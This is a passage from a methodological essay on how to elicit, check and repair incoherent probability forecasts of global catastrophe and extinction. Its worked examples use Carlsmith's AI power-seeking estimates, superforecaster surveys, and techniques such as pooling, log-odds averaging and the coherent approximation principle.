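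| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

A chain also shows where people disagree, which direct estimates of existential catastrophe do not. Carlsmith and the superforecasters gave similar probabilities for a trillion dollars of damage, but their probabilities for disempowerment differed by a factor of ten.

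The main drawback of a chain is that it covers only the route it describes. An AI developer might release a dangerous system by accident, even if it was not attractive to deploy. Carlsmith therefore treats the product of the probabilities as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two. The estimate was also unstable. Optimistic and pessimistic answers to the six questions gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and by May 2022 Carlsmith's overall figure had risen above 10%.

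People who reuse a chain of conditional steps can easily drop the conditions. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls Carlsmith's version a leading formulation of the argument but restates its steps without their conditions. The restated steps are fine for discussing whether the steps are true, but their probabilities could not simply be multiplied.

### Do long chains give answers that are too low?

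Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, argues that multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make almost anything look improbable. His example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each. Once Trump had passed four of them, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave 74%.

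Yudkowsky's main complaint is that people don't update enough when they imagine the earlier steps coming true. Suppose Trump had to pass six stages and was equally likely to be a strong candidate, with a 90% chance at every stage, or a weak one, with a 10% chance. Each stage on its own then has a 50% chance, and multiplying the six gives 1.6%. The correct chance of passing all six is (0.9⁶ + 0.1⁶) ÷ 2 = 27%. If he passed the first four, he would almost certainly be the strong candidate, and his chance of passing the last two would be 81%.

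The wiki article *Multiple stage fallacy* accepts that Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance in advance. His clearer error was giving Trump only a 50% chance of passing each of the last two stages, even assuming he had passed the first four.

Yudkowsky also points out that people overlook alternative routes and avoid probabilities near 0% and 100%. But avoiding extreme probabilities distorts direct estimates too. The table below assumes six equally likely steps and a forecaster whose every answer is drawn towards 50%, with the 10% weight used earlier to illustrate partition dependence:

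| Correct probability | Correct answer to each step | Estimate from the chain | Direct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 95% | 55% | 71% |
| 5% | 61% | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 32% | 0.14% | 5.1% |

The chain is further from the truth than the direct estimate when the outcome is likely, but it is nearly right when the outcome is very unlikely and the direct estimate is about 50 times too high. This supports using chains for questions about extinction, provided forecasters take the conditions seriously. If they don't, the error can be as large as in the Trump example.

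Carlsmith replies that using fewer steps, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to happen. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) discusses the same mistake, in which people fail to multiply the probabilities of independent events. If ten independent steps each have a 90% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is only 35%, which few people would guess from the individual numbers.

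Carlsmith also tried a three-step chain, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This agreement is weak evidence that the number of steps didn't matter, because Carlsmith had already thought in terms of the six-step version and deliberately kept the answers consistent.

The direction of the bias also depends on which outcome the chain describes. Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* summarizes Nate Soares's objection that several things must all go right for humanity to survive. If there are six and a forecaster gives each a 90% chance, survival has a 53% chance and catastrophe 47%. Underestimating each step would then make catastrophe look too likely. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* points out that a list of alternative routes to disaster can have the same effect. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance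 each give a total risk of 9.6%, but a forecaster who answers 3% for each gets 26%.

### How reviewers' products compared with their direct estimates

Carlsmith published the answers of 12 invited reviewers and 21 superforecasters, most of whom gave both an overall probability and a probability for each step. The overall figures range from zero to more than 77%.

Nine of the invited reviewers answered all six steps, and eight of them gave an overall figure within one percentage point of their product. Among the superforecasters, 17 gave a complete set of single numbers, and 13 of their overall figures closely matched the product. Most people had probably just multiplied, so their answers can't show what they would have said directly. The exceptions are more informative:

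| Forecaster | Product of the steps | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer Daniel Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% |
| Superforecaster, AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| Superforecaster, AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Superforecaster, non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Superforecaster, non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |

The product is lower in four of the five cases, as Yudkowsky would predict. But the two largest gaps may exist simply because both AI experts entered a probability that assumed the first four steps, instead of an overall one. Their overall estimates, 5% and 15%, were identical to their answers for the disempowerment step.

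The group medians don't settle the matter either, since the medians for the steps need not multiply to the overall median. In the first round, in September 2022, the superforecasters' median overall estimate was 0.3%, and the product of their medians for the six steps was 0.9%. By May 2023 the overall median was the larger figure, at 1%, and the product was 0.2%.

### Sharing points among exclusive outcomes

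Forecasters can also rule out inversions by dividing 100 points among mutually exclusive outcomes, as the Delphi panel did. This takes less effort than a chain, but the choice of categories influences the answers.

Whole points are also too coarse for rare events. A forecaster who agreed with the XPT superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction from AI would have to answer 0 or 1. It helps to ask for the probability of a catastrophe first, and then have forecasters divide 100 points among catastrophes of different sizes. Someone who gives 2.13% to an AI catastrophe and 18 of the 100 points to extinction arrives at 0.38% without typing a tiny number.

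### A curve of death tolls

The XPT asked about the death of 10% of humanity and about a fall to fewer than 5,000 people, with nothing in between. A respondent who pictures "nearly everyone" dying may mean a loss of 99.99%, which would leave about 800,000 people, 160 times the 5,000 threshold. Adding questions about losses between those two levels would show the difference between forecasts of near-total loss and forecasts of a fall below 5,000.

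Forecasters can draw a curve showing the chance that deaths exceed each share of humanity. The curve can't rise as the share grows, so exceeding a higher threshold never gets a higher probability than exceeding a lower one. If forecasters have given only two points, a researcher can fill in the rest by assuming a shape for the curve. A common choice is a power law, in which every tenfold increase in deaths multiplies the probability by the same factor.

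Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 survey covers three levels of harm, so a power law fitted to the first two can be checked against the third, extinction. For weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, the median chance was 25% for a million deaths and 10% for a billion. The chance falls by a factor of 0.4 over a thousandfold increase in deaths, so under a power law each tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.74. The world population was about 6.7 billion, which is 0.83 of a tenfold step above a billion on a log scale, so the predicted chance of extinction is 10% × 0.74^0.83 = 7.8%.

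| Cause | 1 million deaths | 1 billion deaths | Extinction, from the curve | Extinction, survey median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 7.8% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 4.1% | 5% |
| Worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 2.5% | 0.05% |

A power law based on deaths gives a reasonable prediction for nanotechnology and AI, but its prediction for pandemics is 50 times too high. It assumes that the last survivors are no harder to kill than anyone else, which fits respondents' views on pandemics poorly.

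The choice of curve matters even between two fixed points. The Forecasting Research Institute reports superforecaster medians of about 9% for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and 1% for extinction. One can connect them with a power law in the number of deaths, or with one in the number of survivors, in which every tenfold fall in survivors multiplies the probability by the same factor:

| Share of humanity killed | Power law in deaths | Power law in survivors |
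|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 9% |
| 50% | 1.9% | 8.2% |
| 95% | 1.05% | 5.8% |
| 99.99% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| All but 5,000 people | 1% | 1% |

Both curves are coherent, but their figures for a 95% loss differ by a factor of more than five. Metaculus forecasters gave a 10% chance that a catastrophe would cause a loss that large, close to the 12% implied by the power law in deaths (1.05 ÷ 9). The power law also implies that 95% of disasters of that size would go on to cause extinction, while the Metaculus forecast for a similar step was 22%. Asking forecasters for a third point is safer than relying on either curve.

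Curves fitted to historical data have the same weakness. *Can a war cause human extinction* criticizes the political scientist Bear Braumoeller's power law for wars, which implies that any given war has a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people. The essay argues that very large wars are rarer than the curve predicts, so fitting it only to the deadliest wars would lower the estimate enormously. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* finds that the chance drops abruptly once annual deaths exceed about 0.1% of the world population, and puts the most weight on the largest conflicts. But no conflict on record came close to killing everyone, so even the best-fitting curve must be extrapolated far beyond the data.

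### Direct questions with an automatic check

The least restrictive design keeps the direct questions and has software compare the answers. If someone enters 2% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction, the program divides the second by the first, displays a message that extinction would follow 150% of catastrophes, and invites the person to revise either number. It can also show the implied probability when the answers are coherent. A forecaster who enters 5% and 4.9% may not have realized that these answers imply only a 2% chance that humanity survives a catastrophe.

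Good Judgment's survey made a similar check by hand, asking superforecasters whether the product of their probabilities for each step differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. An automatic version could have shown AI expert 9 the 0.4% and the 15% side by side and asked which was closer to what they believed.

The check finds only the contradictions its designers anticipated, and a bored respondent may change whichever number is easier to change. Researchers should therefore ask for a reason with each revision. They should also save the original answers, which are needed to study how often people contradict themselves.

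### Whether these designs improve accuracy

Nobody appears to have compared the four designs using human forecasts on questions that later resolved. The closest evidence is an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, in which a method similar to the automatic check made language models' forecasts more accurate as well as more coherent, though people may respond differently.

The evidence on chains is mostly anecdotal. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters used this kind of breakdown all the time, but they may have been accurate for other reasons.

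In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested whether conditional questions are informative. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, and turned the warning signs the interviewees suggested into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how each answer would change their forecast of extinction from AI by 2100. The questions resolving by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. Informativeness here means how much forecasters expect to change their minds, not whether the new forecasts would be more accurate. The method took so much work that McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future.

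### Asking about permanent disempowerment

A curve of death tolls can't include disempowerment that kills nobody. Dividing points among outcomes can include it, but only if every combination of deaths and loss of control has its own box. A branching chain of questions works best for disempowerment. Forecasters first estimate how likely humanity is to permanently lose control, and then how likely mass death is if it does and if it doesn't.

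Suppose a forecaster accepts Carlsmith's 5.4% estimate for disempowerment by 2070. They think a catastrophe has a 50% chance if that happens and a 4% chance otherwise. Their overall probability of catastrophe is 0.054 × 50% + 0.946 × 4% = 6.5%.

The question about disempowerment should come before any question about whether it would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave the step from disempowerment to existential catastrophe 95%, and the superforecasters gave it 40%. Carlsmith's summary treats this difference as largely a matter of ethics. The chain also covers only disempowerment by AI systems that seek power against people's intentions, so the possibility that people voluntarily hand control to machines would need a separate branch.

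## Repairing one person's incoherent estimates

Many surveys have already collected answers that contradict each other, and a better questionnaire can't fix those answers. An analyst who wants to use them has to change at least one. Coherentizing means replacing an incoherent set of estimates with a coherent set close to it.

Take a forecaster who gives near-extinction (a fall of at least 95% in the human population) a 5% chance by 2100 and extinction an 8% chance. A bookmaker sells this person a ticket that pays $1 on extinction for 8 cents, and buys from them a ticket that pays $1 on near-extinction for 5 cents. Both prices are fair by the forecaster's own estimates, but the forecaster is 3 cents down before anything happens and can't win it back:

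| Outcome | Extinction ticket | Near-extinction ticket | Forecaster's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No near-extinction | $0 | $0 | −3 cents |
| Near-extinction with survivors | $0 | −$1 | −$1.03 |
| Extinction | +$1 | −$1 | −3 cents |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists several objections to this reasoning. The forecaster can refuse to bet, and a bookmaker who reversed both trades would give them a sure gain. The loss shows that the two prices contradict each other, but it is a weak reason to change one's mind.

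An argument from accuracy doesn't need any bets. Score each estimate by its squared error, (estimate − result)², where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This is half the Brier score used earlier. Moving both estimates to 6.5% lowers the total in every possible outcome:

| Outcome | 5% and 8% | 6.5% and 6.5% |
|---|---|---|
| No near-extinction | 0.00890 | 0.00845 |
| Near-extinction with survivors | 0.90890 | 0.87845 |
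| Extinction | 1.74890 | 1.74845 |

The forecaster therefore knows today that the second pair will have a better total score whatever happens, although the score on one of the two questions may get worse. If neither event happens, the error on extinction falls from 0.0064 to 0.0042, but the error on near-extinction rises from 0.0025 to 0.0042.

For any incoherent set of estimates, some coherent set scores better in every possible outcome, and no set scores better than a coherent one in every outcome. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved this for squared error. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved it for every continuous proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if people expect their best score when they report exactly what they believe.

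A pair of estimates can be plotted as a point, with the probability of near-extinction on the horizontal axis and the probability of extinction on the vertical axis. The three possible outcomes are the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the coherent pairs fill the triangle between them. The pair (5%, 8%) lies just outside. Moving it to the triangle's nearest point brings it closer to all three corners. The squared distance to a corner is the total squared error if that outcome occurs, so the move reduces the error in every case.

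The theorem allows more than one replacement. Predd and colleagues give the example of a narrower event at 95% and a wider one at 55%. Changing these to 60% and 90% respectively would improve the score whatever happened, and so would changing both to 75%. Neither replacement beats the other in every outcome.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the replacement is close to the truth. If humanity avoids near-extinction, moving to 6.5% will have cut the forecaster's error by 5%, while answering 0.1% to both questions would have cut it by more than 99.9%.

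The argument also assumes that forecasts don't affect the outcome, a condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) discusses at length. One survey answer can hardly affect the outcome, but a famous forecast of extinction might frighten governments into preventing it.

### Pooling neighbouring answers

When each event contains the next, a short procedure called the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds the nearest coherent set by squared distance:

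1. List the answers from the widest event to the narrowest.
2. Go down the list until an answer is higher than the one before it, and replace both with their average.
3. If that average is higher than the answer before the pair, add that answer to the group and average all its members again.
4. Once the order is right, carry on down the list.

Suppose someone answers 6% for a catastrophe, 2% for the loss of half of humanity, 3% for near-extinction and 1% for extinction. The 3% is higher than the 2% before it, so both are replaced by their average, 2.5%. That is below 6% and above 1%, so the final estimates are 6%, 2.5%, 2.5% and 1%.

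Step 3 matters for a list such as 5%, 3%, 2%, 5%. The last two answers average 3.5%, which is higher than the 3% before them. Pooling all three gives 5%, 3.33%, 3.33%, 3.33%.

Lowering any narrower answer that exceeds the wider one, so that the two match, would turn the first list into 6%, 2%, 2%, 1%. This assumes that the 2% was right and the 3% was wrong. It also loses the guarantee, as does raising the wider answer instead. For the original pair of 5% and 8%, lowering extinction to 5% would score worse if extinction happened (1.805 against 1.749), and raising near-extinction to 8% would score worse if neither event happened (0.0128 against 0.0089).

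### Percentage points or odds

The averaging method makes little difference for 5% and 8%, but a large one when the two estimates are far apart. If a forecaster gives the wider event 0.1% and the narrower one 5%, the plain average is 2.55%. An alternative is to average the logarithms of the odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds. The odds against the two events are 999 to 1 and 19 to 1, so their geometric mean is √(999 × 19), or about 138 to 1, which is a probability of 0.72%.

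Each average is the nearest coherent point for a different measure of distance. The plain average goes with squared error. The log-odds average goes with the logarithmic score, whose penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. These are the total penalties:

| Score and outcome | 0.1% and 5% | Both 2.55% | Both 0.72% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, neither event | 0.0025 | 0.0013 | 0.0001 |
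| Squared, wider event only | 1.0005 | 0.9503 | 0.9857 |
| Squared, both events | 1.9005 | 1.8993 | 1.9713 |
| Logarithmic, neither event | 0.0523 | 0.0517 | 0.0145 |
| Logarithmic, wider event only | 6.959 | 3.695 | 4.940 |
| Logarithmic, both events | 9.903 | 7.338 | 9.866 |

The 0.72% beats the original answers in every outcome on the logarithmic score, but loses to them on squared error if both events happen. Philosophers have used disagreements like this to question the argument itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is plausible that a person may rationally keep their incoherent answers if different reasonable scores lead to different replacements and each replacement risks doing badly on another score. For a single inverted pair, the plain average avoids this problem, at least with these two scores, because it beats the original answers on both in every outcome.

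That makes plain averaging the cautious choice, but not always the sensible one. Averaging 0.1% for the wider event with 5% for the narrower one gives 2.55%, which is 25 times the original estimate for the wider event, so the 0.1% has almost no influence on the result. If people's errors on rare events are multiplicative, so that someone who means 1% is as likely to answer 0.5% as 2%, then the two answers are equally informative, and averaging their log odds gives them equal weight. Plain averaging suits answers in the tens of percent, where people are about as likely to be a few points too high as too low. It also suits decisions where underestimating a disaster is far worse than overestimating it.

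### Giving one answer more weight

If a forecaster studied one question for weeks and guessed at the other, the repair can give the studied estimate more weight. For example, if the 5% for near-extinction gets three times the weight of the 8% for extinction, both become (3 × 5% + 8%) ÷ 4 = 5.75%. Averaging log odds with the same weights turns 0.1% and 5% into 0.27%, compared with 0.72% under equal weights.

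If the errors are random, each answer's weight should be inversely proportional to the square of its typical error. An answer with half the other's typical error gets four times the weight, which would put the first pair at 5.6%. The accuracy guarantee then applies to the weighted sum of squared errors. Analysts should set the weights before seeing the repaired figures, because they could otherwise choose weights that produce any result between the two original answers.

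Weights also help with a second objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, from the philosophers Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson. Suppose someone knows that a trick coin has a 70% chance of landing heads, and believes 70% for heads and 60% for tails. The nearest coherent pair by squared distance is 55% and 45%, which changes the one number they had good evidence for. Every other pair that has a lower squared error than theirs however the coin lands also changes that number.

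In practice, it is better to hold the well-supported number fixed and change only the other, which gives 70% and 30%. The new pair is no longer guaranteed to score better than the old one, because it scores worse if the coin lands tails, but nobody who knows the coin would prefer 55%. Few estimates about extinction rest on evidence this firm, so analysts will rarely have good reason to hold one completely fixed.

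### Disempowerment and other sums

Extinction and the permanent disempowerment of survivors exclude each other, so their probabilities must add up to the probability of "either". Suppose a forecaster answers 4% for extinction, 3% for disempowerment of survivors and 5% for either. The parts add up to 7%, two points too many. By squared distance, the nearest coherent set spreads the error equally, taking two-thirds of a point from each part and adding two-thirds to the total. Other distances divide it differently:

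| Event | Answer | Equal shifts | Log odds | Rescaled shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 4% | 3.33% | 3.38% | 3.92% |
| Disempowerment of survivors | 3% | 2.33% | 2.53% | 2.94% |
| Either | 5% | 5.67% | 5.91% | 6.86% |

The last column follows a method from *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew 2018). The method treats the answers as shares of all possible outcomes: 4% for extinction, 3% for disempowerment and 95% for neither. These add up to 102%, so it divides each by 1.02. This lowers "neither" by about 1.9 percentage points and each of the two disasters by less than 0.1.

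Pettigrew shows that repairing estimates by minimizing squared distance adds the same amount to every probability, while minimizing generalized Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory, multiplies every probability by the same factor. In one example, an expert gives a 50% chance of an influenza pandemic in 2019 and a 10% chance of no pandemic. Adding the same amount to each gives 70% and 30%, while rescaling gives 83% and 17%.

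Equal shifts can produce negative probabilities when an estimate is small. If the three answers are 0.5% for extinction, 6% for disempowerment and 4% for either, each has to move by 0.83 points, and extinction ends up at −0.33%. The nearest coherent set without a negative number is 0%, 5% and 5%, but a forecaster who saw a one-in-200 chance of extinction would then appear to call it impossible. The log-odds method gives 0.39%, 4.71% and 5.10%, which keeps the extinction estimate above zero. This is a strong reason to prefer log odds when a sum includes a rare event.

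As before, an answer the person trusts more can be given more weight, and each answer then moves in inverse proportion to its weight. If the 4% for extinction has four times the weight of each of the others, the equal-shift result becomes 3.78% for extinction and 2.11% and 5.89% for the other two.

### Events that do not form a chain

When questions differ in both cause and deadline, the estimates must satisfy several overlapping rules. The general method lists every possible outcome and marks each event 1 if it happens in that outcome and 0 if it doesn't. Any assignment of probabilities to the outcomes then gives a coherent set of estimates, and every coherent set can be produced this way. A computer searches for the assignment whose estimates are closest to the forecaster's answers.

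Repairing estimates can be difficult because there may be so many possible outcomes. A chain of ten nested events has only 11, but ten logically unconnected events have 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and thirty have over a billion. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, note that the problem is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. Their method repairs small groups of related answers in turn, repeating the cycle until nothing changes.

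This is fast, but for rules about order it may stop short of the nearest set. Suppose someone gives a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 a 3% chance, one from AI by 2100 a 3.2% chance, and one from AI by 2050 a 4% chance. The last event lies inside both of the others:

| Catastrophe | Answer | One pair at a time | Nearest coherent set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause, by 2050 | 3% | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| AI, by 2100 | 3.2% | 3.35% | 3.4% |
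| AI, by 2050 | 4% | 3.35% | 3.4% |

Repairing the two estimates for 2050 first moves both to 3.5%, which puts the estimate for AI by 2050 above the one for AI by 2100. Averaging those two gives 3.35%, and the process stops because the estimates now satisfy every rule. Starting with the other pair would have led to a different result. For a questionnaire with a handful of questions, a standard optimization program can avoid this imprecision by finding the nearest coherent set of estimates directly.

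The method also misses any contradiction that spans more events than its groups contain. For example, no two of the estimates above (4%, 3% and 5%) conflict, but the three together are incoherent.

### How far a set of answers is from coherence

The size of the repair is a natural measure of how incoherent someone's estimates were. The size of a sure loss is not enough by itself, because doubling every bet doubles the loss. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which uses such bets to test language models, therefore records only whether a sure loss exists. But if each ticket can pay at most $1, the largest sure loss is fixed, and in cents it equals the total number of percentage points the answers have to move.

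| Wider event | Narrower event | Largest sure loss | Certain gain, squared error | Certain gain, logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 3 cents | 0.0005 | 0.0038 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 4.9 cents | 0.0012 | 0.0378 |
| 50% | 54.9% | 4.9 cents | 0.0012 | 0.0024 |

The gains are the amounts by which the nearest coherent set is certain to beat the original answers. The last two forecasters are equally incoherent when measured by betting losses or squared error, although one was out by a factor of 50 and the other by about a tenth. The fifty-fold error is 16 times worse under the logarithmic score, which is the more useful measure for questions about extinction. For a pair, the certain gain in logarithmic score equals the guaranteed profit in Paleka and colleagues' test of language models.

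A person's estimates can become more accurate without becoming fully coherent. De Bona and Staffel's *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* shows that certain ways of reducing incoherence always improve accuracy, provided that the measures of incoherence and inaccuracy match. For example, moving 5% and 8% to 5.75% and 7.25%, halfway to the nearest coherent pair, lowers the squared error in every outcome.

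The less incoherent of two people isn't necessarily the better forecaster, or even the more rational one. Babic argues that comparing people by their incoherence is unduly sensitive to luck. For instance, if 2100 passes without a near-extinction, someone who had said 5% and 8% will lower both to zero and become coherent without having reasoned any better.

*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) shows that incoherence also doesn't measure calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. For example, an event might happen half the time, and a forecaster might always know in advance whether it will. They could correctly answer 0% or 100% when asked whether it will happen, but always answer 50% when asked whether it won't. Their answers to each question would be perfectly calibrated, but every pair of answers would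 be incoherent.

### Ties and zeros

Pooling gives the two outcomes the same probability, which has an implausible implication. If near-extinction and extinction both have a 6.5% chance, humanity has no chance of recovering from a near-extinction. The forecaster never said this, and it follows only because pooling moves the answers just far enough to make them coherent.

Any pair that adds up to 13% and lies between 6.5% for both events and the swapped answers, 8% for near-extinction and 5% for extinction, also beats the original on squared error in every outcome. A forecaster who thinks three-quarters of near-extinctions would end in extinction can therefore use 7.4% and 5.6%. The swapped answers imply a share of 62.5% and are never worse than the original. If a forecaster thinks the share is only half, no pair both matches that belief and is sure to beat the original, so they should estimate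 the probability of near-extinction again and halve it to get the probability of extinction.

Answers of 0% cause a different problem when log odds are averaged. If someone gives 0% for the wider event and 1% for the narrower one, averaging the log odds changes both to 0%, because the log odds of 0% are negative infinity, which outweighs any other answer. The plain average is 0.5%. An answer of 0% for extinction and 5% for catastrophe is coherent and needs no repair.

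The accuracy argument is of little help here. Under the logarithmic score, someone who called an event impossible receives an infinite penalty if it happens. Predd and colleagues show that a better coherent set of estimates still exists, but in this example any shared value above zero and up to about 0.501% qualifies.

Analysts often replace zeros with a small number before taking logarithms, and the pooled estimate then depends heavily on the number they choose. Replacing the zero with one in a million gives a pooled estimate of 0.01%, and replacing it with 0.1% gives 0.32%. If the form accepted only whole percentages, a zero could mean anything below 0.5%, and the analyst should report results for several replacements. It is better to ask the forecaster whether they meant less than one in a thousand or less than one in a million.

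### When asking again is better

Automatic repair treats a contradiction as noise. Predd and colleagues describe the nearest coherent set as the most likely set of underlying forecasts if random errors of equal size have blurred each answer. Pettigrew explicitly sets aside people who only appear incoherent because of a flaw in how someone measured their beliefs. With surveys about catastrophe, that may be a large share of cases. The misreadings described earlier, and a simple typing slip, produce inversions that averaging makes no sense of:

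| Answers (wider, narrower) | What went wrong | Actual beliefs | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 5% | Typed 0.1 in a percentage box, meaning 10% | 10%, 5% | 2.55% |
| 5%, 10% | Gave the narrower event's chance assuming the wider one happens | 5%, 0.5% | 7.5% |
| 1%, 5% | Left extinction out of "a billion deaths" | 6%, 5% | 3% |

In all three rows the person's beliefs are coherent, and the average misstates both of them. Because the repaired numbers look consistent, readers would not suspect a misunderstanding, though asking the respondent one question would have cleared it up. Yuan and colleagues found similar evidence in an experiment on language models, where reading the reasoning behind the forecasts improved accuracy more than adjusting the numbers alone.

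The size of an inversion helps to decide whether it is worth a follow-up. If each answer has a typical random error of a factor of two, an inversion of 5% and 8% is about half the typical error in the difference between two answers, so noise could easily produce it. An inversion of 0.1% and 5% is about four times that typical error, so noise would almost never produce it. A sensible policy is to repair small inversions automatically and, for large ones, to ask what the person had in mind before showing them any suggested correction.

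This is impossible for old surveys with anonymous respondents. The analyst can instead run the calculation with the plain average, the log-odds average and each original answer in turn. If a decision would be different at 0.72% than at 2.55%, that respondent's answers are too unclear to settle it.

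## Combining incoherent estimates from many forecasters

Averaging a panel's answers gives a coherent result if every forecaster is coherent and everyone answers every question. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* lists both requirements, and surveys about catastrophe often meet neither.

Forecasters who are each coherent can produce an incoherent average if they answer different questions. In an example from Predd and colleagues, Alice gives event A 75% and event B 20%. Bob gives A 60% and gives A and B together 40%. Chris gives 0% to B and 0% to A and B together. The averages are 67.5% for A, 10% for B and 20% for A and B together, so the two events together appear twice as likely as B alone.

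In 2006 the psychologist Daniel Osherson and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi proposed a remedy called the coherent approximation principle. The combined forecast is the coherent set of probabilities with the smallest total squared distance from all the forecasters' answers. A question that a forecaster skips adds nothing to that forecaster's part of the total. In the example, the second event and the combination both move to 15%, and the first event stays at 67.5%.

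With squared distances, the calculation needs only the average answer to each question and the number of people who gave one. That makes it easy to apply to the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The nearest coherent set gives the general event and the loss-of-control event the same probability, which is the average of their two means weighted by the number of respondents:

(1,321 × 16.2% + 661 × 19.4%) ÷ 1,982 = 17.3%

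The average for extinction or disempowerment within 100 years stays at 14.4%, which is already below the general figure. But the result implies that AI can cause extinction or disempowerment only through loss of control, which few respondents would accept. It also rests on the assumption that the gap between the wordings is noise, which is probably false. An analyst who thinks the loss-of-control wording inflated the answers would do better to keep the general figure at 16.2% and lower only the loss-of-control figure.

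### How much repair adds to averaging

For large panels, Predd and colleagues used their method of making small groups of answers coherent, one group at a time. Each group held at most three events, such as A, B and "A and B". Combining 1,598 forecasts about share prices took about ten seconds, compared with several hours for Osherson and Vardi's program.

Predd and colleagues tried the method on five sets of forecasts whose outcomes they knew. Each person had given 34 probabilities, 10 for single events and 24 for combinations. The table shows the average squared error. A person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

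| Subject | People | Original answers | Each person repaired | Plain average | Coherent approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| Basketball, first game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Basketball, second game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| House prices and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

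Repairing each person's forecasts separately cut the error by 9–19%. For whole panels, the coherent approximation had 3–14% less error than the plain average. Its advantage was largest for share prices, probably because the 30 underlying events allowed so many combinations that few received more than one forecast, leaving little to average.

Repair can't raise the squared error, so a more demanding test uses a measure without that guarantee: the average probability given to events that happened minus the average given to events that didn't. Individual repair improved this measure in all five sets. For share prices, it rose from 0.064 to 0.109. Combining the forecasters' estimates then lowered it in four of the five sets, so pooling reduced large errors but also made the forecasts less decisive.

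### Whether to repair or average first

Suppose one forecaster gives the wider event 2% and the narrower one 4%, and another gives them 10% and 2%. Repairing first changes the first person's answers to 3% and 3%, and the averages are then 6.5% and 2.5%. Averaging first gives 6% and 3%, which need no repair. The same happens when the analyst averages log odds:

| Method | Wider event | Narrower event | Implied share |
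|---|---|---|---|
| Repair, then average | 6.5% | 2.5% | 38% |
| Average, then repair | 6.0% | 3.0% | 50% |
| Repair, then average, log odds | 5.4% | 2.4% | 44% |
| Average, then repair, log odds | 4.5% | 2.8% | 62% |

The last column shows the probability of the narrower event if the wider one happens. If these events were catastrophe and extinction, the order of two routine steps would noticeably change how deadly a catastrophe appeared to be. When everyone answers the same questions, the coherent approximation principle gives the same result as averaging first.

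Pettigrew worked out when averaging forecasts and then repairing the average gives the same result as repairing each forecast first. His main results cover exclusive outcomes whose probabilities must add up to 100%, and they require the averaging method to match the repair method. Plain averaging matches repair by equal shifts, and geometric averaging matches repair by rescaling.

The influenza expert from the previous section gave a pandemic 50% and no pandemic 10%. A colleague gives them 20% and 60%. If the analyst repairs each expert's answers by adding the same amount to both so that they total 100%, the experts' probabilities of a pandemic become 70% and 30%, which average 50%. Averaging first gives 35% for each outcome, and the same repair again produces 50%. If the analyst repairs by rescaling instead, the order affects the result here. Repairing first gives 54%, and averaging first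 gives 50%.

These results concern probabilities that fail to add up to 100%, so they don't cover nested questions, where the error is giving a narrower event a higher probability than the wider event that contains it. The forecaster who answered 2% for the wider event and 4% for the narrower one implies 98% for neither event, −2% for the wider event alone and 4% for the narrower one. These already add up to 100%, and only the negative number needs repair. Averaging it with the other forecaster's 8% for the wider event alone gives 3%, which is no longer negative.

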